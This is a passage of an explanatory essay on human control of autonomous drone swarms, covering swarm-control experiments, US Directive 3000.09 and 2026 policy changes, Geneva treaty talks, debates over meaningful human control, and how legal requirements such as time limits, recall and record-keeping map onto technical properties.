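Even when every order arrives, delay can make a swarm hard to direct. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. Participants could order a heading, stop the swarm, or turn on rules that kept the robots together but not too close. Each robot received the ordered heading with a random error, which it then corrected by averaging with its neighbours.

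Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Targets found | Orders given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

With the delay, people found about 16 per cent fewer targets. With the prediction, they recovered most of that loss, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants. But the robots were easy to predict because they moved at half a metre per second, covering only 10 metres in the 20 seconds before an operator could see the effect of an order. A drone at 30 metres per second would cover 600 metres in that time, and it might also turn to avoid something that the display didn't show.

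Surprisingly, the swarm was better connected with the delay, apparently because people waited longer between orders and gave the robots time to settle. Each new heading brought back the random errors, which the robots needed several rounds of averaging to remove. Walker and colleagues call this *neglect benevolence*, meaning that a swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while. Their evidence for this is stronger for cohesion than for mission performance, since people with the delay and no prediction had a better-connected swarm but found fewer targets.

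Waiting to send a new order can sometimes get a swarm to its new goal sooner. Suppose a swarm closes the distance to its goal at a rate of 10 per cent per second, so it slows down as it gets near. It has just set off for a point 100 metres away when the commander decides that it should stop halfway. If the commander sends the new order at once, the swarm takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre of the halfway point. If the commander waits, the swarm reaches that point in about 7 seconds under the old order, and the commander can then order it to stay there. But if the new goal lay in the opposite direction, waiting would make the swarm arrive later.

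*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm that calculates the best time to give an order. An experiment in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better if the display shows the values the swarm is converging on. People still tend to act too early, according to *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues).

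Software may help less than the theory suggests. Li and colleagues gave some participants a program that calculated the best sequence of behaviours for ten simulated robots after the participants set how long each behaviour should last. They used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, and as a group they neither completed more maps nor found shorter paths than people without it. Some waited up to eight seconds for a result, and the program sometimes seemed to fail to account for obvious obstacles.

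Verbruggen notes that if a swarm has partly broken up, repeated orders to regroup can break it up further. She points out that many military tasks need quick decisions, so a swarm that responds best when its operator waits may be unsuitable for them. She also cites researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort a mission if an emergent swarm began to behave dangerously.

### How strongly a swarm should respond

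A swarm should not always follow its commander as closely as possible, because the commander may be wrong. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that choose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. An operator could place beacons to attract them. A weak beacon drew in most of the exploring robots that came near it. A strong beacon also sent robots out from their base and made them ignore other sites.

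When hidden traps surrounded the best site and the operator kept directing robots toward it, the swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with the strong beacon but never more than 21 per cent with the weak one. With the strong beacon, an operator with false information could also push the swarm to choose any site, however poor. But the weak beacon had little effect later in the mission, when few robots were still exploring, so an operator who learned something important late could hardly use it to redirect the swarm.

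Designers can require every member of a swarm to obey a recall at once, even if the swarm weighs a commander's suggestions about where to search against what its members have found. They can also make the first step of the recall something each drone does alone, such as disarming itself, so that the commander doesn't have to wait for the swarm to settle.

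## What do law and policy require, and can any proof meet it?

The law of war and current military policy require people to judge the use of force and answer for it, but they mostly don't specify how much judgement is enough or when a person must exercise it. Proofs can help with requirements that engineers can write as conditions on a machine, such as a limit on where and for how long a swarm may act. Proofs can't show that an attack spares civilians or that its harm is not excessive, because both depend on facts and values that no sensor measures.

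### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and it sets conditions for developing and fielding such weapons. When the 2023 version came out, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

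A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If a commander orders a swarm to attack a particular column of tanks, the swarm is semi-autonomous even if its members divide the tanks among themselves, because software may prioritise selected targets and choose when to fire. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model in an area, the swarm is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group. A swarm can therefore coordinate in sophisticated ways without being an autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, even if they find the targets that other weapons strike.

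Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people. A swarm that protects a base by intercepting other drones could qualify. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

Several of the directive's other requirements are specific enough to compare with the theory. Testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour and provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries. This is a lower standard than proof, which is reasonable because testing can't rule out everything a cleverer enemy might do. Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating the system's functions, but they can't deactivate them immediately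 if the swarm is out of contact.

Weapons must also complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or obtain more input from the operator. A jammed swarm can't obtain more input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits, though it may continue without contact until then. The directive therefore permits a compromise such as expiring authorisation, but it doesn't set a maximum time or area.

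### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It says the speed of war and enemies' use of AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law.

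A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This may accurately describe current practice, but neither the directive nor the doctrine requires that practice to continue, so the department could change it.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon has not published a revision, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. It may have revised the directive without publishing it, since the April doctrine also came into force without an announcement. Senator Ruben Gallego's office wrote to the Pentagon to warn against any revision that shortens testing or makes it harder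 for commanders to exercise judgement.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Graph theorists use the word differently, to mean that leaders can move their followers into any arrangement, so a swarm could be uncontrollable in their sense and still obey every recall. The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A proof can cover conditions beyond the intended ones, but only if its assumptions include them.

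Published rules also don't show how closely officials follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The principles come from a non-binding memo, some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent 300. But the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

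The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed stricter rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that covered systems would have to let humans supervise and intervene, provide monitoring data, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and include fail-safes that enable manual control. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them.

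Some of this language seems written for a single vehicle. One person can't manually fly a hundred drones, so a fail-safe for a swarm would have to mean something like disarming every drone and sending it home. Jamming also makes it impossible to guarantee that a person can intervene at any moment. If the final text accepts permission that expires automatically as a substitute for a live order, a swarm could comply, though with a delay.

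The proposal is not law. The House passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's version by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

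### Treaty talks in Geneva

International talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible instrument since 2023, without settling whether it would be binding. The group's last session before the convention's review conference ended in September 2026.

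Under the group's drafts, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and limit the rest. The group had already listed limits on the types of target, duration, area and scale of an operation in a report it adopted by consensus in 2023. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that leaves much of the disagreement unresolved.

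In November the review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called the outcome a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

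Both reactions are reasonable. States have moved from discussing an instrument on autonomous weapons to drafting one, but for now no treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so the general law of war governs them.

### The case for control in advance

The United States is the leading supporter of the view that people can exercise control before launch, through mission limits, testing and command responsibility. Russia and India have also argued against a new treaty, saying existing law is adequate, but they don't necessarily accept the American conditions.

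Commanders have always made some decisions they can't take back. A gunner can't recall a shell, and some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The law allows this if the commander has taken feasible precautions and has good reason to expect a lawful result. On this view, a swarm that is allowed to attack only radar sites, in one valley, for the next 20 minutes differs from a missile only in degree.

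Control through limits set before the mission also works under jamming, which prevents live supervision. Approval during the mission may add less than people hope. If one person reviews every decision from a hundred drones, each decision gets about six seconds, whereas a planner can spend hours on the mission's limits and consult lawyers and engineers.

The argument weakens as missions last longer and cover more ground. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of an area about once an hour. If a commander approves a mission over one square kilometre for ten minutes, there is about a 15 per cent chance that any vehicle arrives unexpectedly. If the mission covers 100 square kilometres for six hours, about 600 vehicles will arrive. The commander makes one decision in each case, but has considered far less of what will actually happen in the larger mission.

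### The case for judging each attack

Richard Moyes and his disarmament group, Article 36, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that states negotiate a treaty to ensure such control over a weapon's critical functions. Supporters differ on how much control is required, but a demanding version requires a person to judge each attack, or a group of attacks so narrow that the same facts apply to all of them.

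This view starts from the legal duties of proportionality and precaution, which fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They have to assess the harm and advantage expected from that particular attack. If one approval covers 50 strikes over two days, the facts will differ from strike to strike, and nobody will have weighed most of those facts. Moyes argues that human decision-making stops being meaningful if people don't know how a system reached its decision, where its information came from or how current it was.

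A narrow group of attacks could still include several strikes. An officer might check six vehicles in a column and approve strikes on all of them, with the approval ending if the column reaches a village. The swarm could then decide which drone goes to which vehicle without taking over any of the officer's judgement.

Anthropic, an AI company whose systems the Pentagon uses, holds that humans should make the final decision to use force, and fell out with the Pentagon over this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV. Better technology could resolve the reliability concern, but not the objection that a machine should never make such a decision.

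The main practical objection is that requiring approval doesn't ensure judgement. Automation bias and fatigue could reduce approval to pressing a button. The requirement would also rule out using some swarms when they are jammed, and some defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to assess. Supporters can accept losing some capability, since the law already forbids attacks when nobody can take the required precautions. Defence against incoming missiles is a harder case, because people may die while the system waits for approval and the targets are not people.

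### The case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. China has also supported a ban, but its definition includes only weapons with several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop, so the ban might cover very few designs.

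If users can't foresee what a weapon will strike, when or where, they can't apply the rules of distinction and proportionality to it. Setting a time limit or appointing a responsible officer doesn't give them that knowledge. The law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit as it requires, so a ban would mainly turn a general principle into a rule that states can apply before anyone uses the weapon, rather than leaving courts to decide case by case after people have died.

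The proposal is compatible with either view of human control, because states could prohibit unpredictable weapons and still disagree about who must approve the rest. The difficulty is defining "unpredictable". A strict standard could prohibit almost any system that responds to its surroundings, while every manufacturer will claim to meet a loose one.

### What an approval covers

All sides accept that a commander makes a decision when approving a mission, but they disagree about whether this also counts as a decision about a target the commander has never seen.

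Suppose a commander approves attacks until noon on any rocket launcher in a certain forest. At 11:40 a drone finds one. Under the American approach, the commander can be said to have decided on this attack by approving the type of target, place and time. Someone who wants a judgement for each attack would reply that the commander approved only a description of possible targets. The launcher might be parked beside refugees, and nobody would have decided whether this attack was worth the risk to them.

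The reply seems right about proportionality, which depends on the particular target's surroundings. It is weaker when those surroundings hardly vary, as with a warship far out at sea. Advance approval is therefore easier to defend when the facts it relies on are unlikely to change before the attack. The swarm's size and method of coordination do not settle whether such approval is defensible, though jamming makes it harder to learn that the facts have changed.

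### How much predictability is enough

People often argue about predictability without specifying what needs to be predicted. As with the box of airspace for Perdix, a commander needs to know whether the swarm could attack anything outside the approved area, but not which drone will search which field.

A swarm can also be predictable on average and still surprise its commander. If good tests show that one mission in a hundred leads to an unintended strike, the commander can foresee the rate but not which mission will go wrong or who will be hit. Some people would regard that as a known risk, like the risk that artillery will miss. Others would object that artillery shells usually land near the aiming point, whereas a swarm that misidentifies a target may strike something kilometres away that nobody was considering.

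The directive accepts that some failures will happen and asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no figure for those levels. Officials would have to decide how many unintended strikes to accept, in which conditions and on what evidence. That decision becomes harder if designers randomise the swarm's behaviour to confuse enemies.

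### One weapon or many

Lawyers reviewing a swarm have to decide what counts as the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

If each drone counts as a separate weapon, reviewers might approve every model in a swarm without anyone assessing how they behave together, and could miss a problem like the robot with broken wheels that held a whole swarm in place. If the swarm counts as one weapon, reviewers have to consider the coordination rules. But the swarm's membership may change from day to day, so they also have to decide whether it becomes a different weapon when ten drones are replaced with another model or half the swarm is lost. Directive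 3000.09 requires a new senior review when the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, but it has no rule for a change in numbers.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the weapon is increasingly the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, physical or not, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They want the United States to lead in this technology, not to slow its development. Their definition would cover software that chooses targets for other machines, which could otherwise escape review because it isn't physical.

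This definition fits central control better than a decentralised swarm, in which no single program makes the decision. Each member runs its own copy of the program, and the choice of target may come from messages among all the copies. The experts' drafts in Geneva fit a decentralised swarm better because they covered an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other components. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for updating the definitions instead of completely rewriting them.

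The most sensible approach is probably to review the swarm as one weapon, including its coordination rules and the range of sizes and mixtures it may have. A swarm reviewed this way can still carry out several attacks that each need their own assessment, just as one rifle can be fired at different people for different reasons.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough for a jammer whose effects are well understood, but it would be very short for a defensive swarm with learned behaviour, unless that information included thorough tests of the whole swarm.

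### How members' judgements combine

In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that the rule that turns members' readings into a group action determines where investigators can later find a human decision. He describes three patterns: a small group that acts only when every member's own threshold is met, a large group that succeeds when enough members reach their targets, and a group in which one lead member coordinates while the others follow.

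Oktenli considers responsibility easy to trace when every member must be satisfied, because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. This follows only if people make the confirmations, but five drones can each reach a 95 per cent threshold without anyone having looked at the target.

Similar rules can apply to identifying a vehicle. Suppose each of five drones mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one 10 per cent of the time and correctly recognises a military one 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the three rules give very different results.

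| Rule | Civilian vehicle passes as military | Military vehicle recognised | Difficulty for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% | A machine's agreement may look like a person's approval |
| Any three are enough | 0.9% | 99% | Perhaps no single drone's reading made the difference |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% | The followers repeat the leader's mistake |

The excellent results for voting in the table depend on the five robots making errors independently. If all five run the same software and misread the same kind of roof rack, a civilian vehicle passes as a target 10 per cent of the time under every voting rule.

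Voting also makes it harder to say what caused a mistake. Suppose four of five drones wrongly classify a vehicle as military when three votes are enough. Had any one of the four been right, the result would have been the same, so investigators can't single out one drone's reading as the cause. They can still work out which people are responsible for the attack without tracing it to particular drones. They can ask who set the threshold at three, who tested whether the drones make the same errors, and who sent the swarm to a place with civilian traffic.

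A leader drone makes the decision easier to locate, but anyone who deceives or captures it misdirects the entire group. If members choose a new leader when contact fails, investigators also have to know which drone was leading at the time, and there may have been two if a communication failure split the group. As Oktenli points out, it also matters whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

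It can be impossible to hold any individual responsible for unlawful harm, even when the facts are clear. A state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, but convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. An officer who relied in good faith on a faulty test report may have had neither. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be punished for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but the doctrine doesn't cover a drone's actions because a drone can't commit a crime. These limits apply to ordinary weapons too, but a swarm involves more designers, testers and operators, each of whom may have made only a small mistake.

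Oktenli cites four difficulties set out by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI: unsettled law, unpredictable software, the number of people involved, and the commander's inability to foresee what a system will do. Oktenli treats only the last as partly an engineering problem. That seems too narrow, because better design and testing can also make software more predictable.

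### What records can show

A good record lets investigators reconstruct much of what happened. According to the Lieber Institute article, it can show which sensors agreed, what probability the system gave to an identification, what that probability depended on, when each step happened and whether the answer kept changing. If engineers keep the exact software version, they can also rerun it on the recorded inputs and test whether a different reading would have changed the result.

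Designers can make tampering with a log detectable by including in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one to hide it, and copies held elsewhere would reveal those changes. This doesn't protect against entries that were false when first recorded.

A record alone also cannot establish that the sensors were right. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who slowly distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The members' records would agree with one another, and the probabilities would look orderly. Investigators would need outside evidence, such as satellite images or witnesses, to discover the deception. He therefore wants reviewers to examine how a system protects its incoming data as well as how it keeps its logs.

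Swarms have additional problems with missing records. A one-way attack drone's logs are lost when it explodes unless it transmits them first, and jamming may prevent that. If two parts of a swarm lose contact with each other, investigators may recover messages from only one part and wrongly conclude that the other received and ignored them. The unconfirmed attack by ten drones near Chasiv Yar may have left no record.

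Records of the operator's actions have limits too. They can show that an officer opened an image at 10:14:03 and approved the strike two seconds later, which is good evidence of haste. But if the officer waited 40 seconds, the log can't show whether they spent that time thinking carefully or looking at another screen.

### Matching requirements to technical properties

Before engineers can prove that a swarm meets a requirement, somebody has to turn the requirement into a precise condition. This is fairly easy for limits in time and area. For every member $i$ and time $t$,

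$$\text{permitted}_i(t) \;\Rightarrow\; p_i(t) \in A \ \text{ and } \ t \le t_0 + T$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the member's position, $A$ the approved area, $t_0$ the time of the approval and $T$ its duration. A member has permission to use force only while it is inside the area and the approval has not expired. Each member can check this alone, even when the swarm is partitioned, as long as its position estimate and clock are accurate. The area needs a margin because a weapon's effects may reach beyond the drone's position.

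Foreseeability is harder to express. One possible version is

$$P_e(B) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

where $B$ is a bad outcome, $E$ is a list of environments and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability. People have to choose all three. Engineers may be able to establish the inequality for a simple model, but they can't prove that the list contains every situation an enemy might create.

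Proportionality is hard to treat this way. A designer could require expected civilian harm to be less than some multiple of the expected military advantage, but the law provides no common unit for the two. The military advantage of attacking a bridge also depends on facts that may not be available to the swarm. If another unit destroyed the only road to the bridge ten minutes ago, attacking the bridge may bring no advantage.

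The combined risk from the swarm's attacks also matters. Ten members whose attacks each carry a small risk to civilians may together create a large one, and they can't calculate the total after a partition cuts communication between them. Commanders can cap the number of attacks by giving each member a fixed share before launch, and this cap holds without communication. It limits the amount of force, but a person still has to decide whether that amount is justified.

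| Requirement | Closest technical property | Can engineers formalise it? | Partial assurance | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | A limit on the chance of a bad outcome | Partly, for listed conditions | Model checking, large-number models and trials | Which outcomes and conditions matter, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Limits in time and area | Barrier functions and expiring authorisation | Yes | Proofs that assume sound positions, clocks and safe commands | Where and how long the facts behind the approval will hold |
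| Ability to intervene | Recall within a stated time | Yes, if contact lasts or permission expires | Signed orders, lapse of permission and workload tests | When to stop, and how much delay is tolerable |
| Distinction | Correct classification of people and objects | Only for labels and marked places | Error rates in tests, no-attack areas and varied sensors | Whether this person or object is a lawful target now |
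| Proportionality | A cap on force or estimated harm | Only for substitutes | Estimates of harm and limits on the number of attacks | Whether expected harm is excessive for the expected advantage |
| Traceability | Complete, tamper-evident records | Largely | Linked log entries, saved software and replay | Whether the inputs were true, and who should answer |

The table has no row for "appropriate levels of human judgment" because engineers can't test a design against that phrase until officials break it down into more specific duties. The Senate committee's list of supervision, intervention and records is a start. But people can end up satisfying a measurable duty instead of serving its purpose. Even if software perfectly enforced a rule giving operators at least 30 seconds for each decision, an exhausted operator could still approve every attack without thinking about it.
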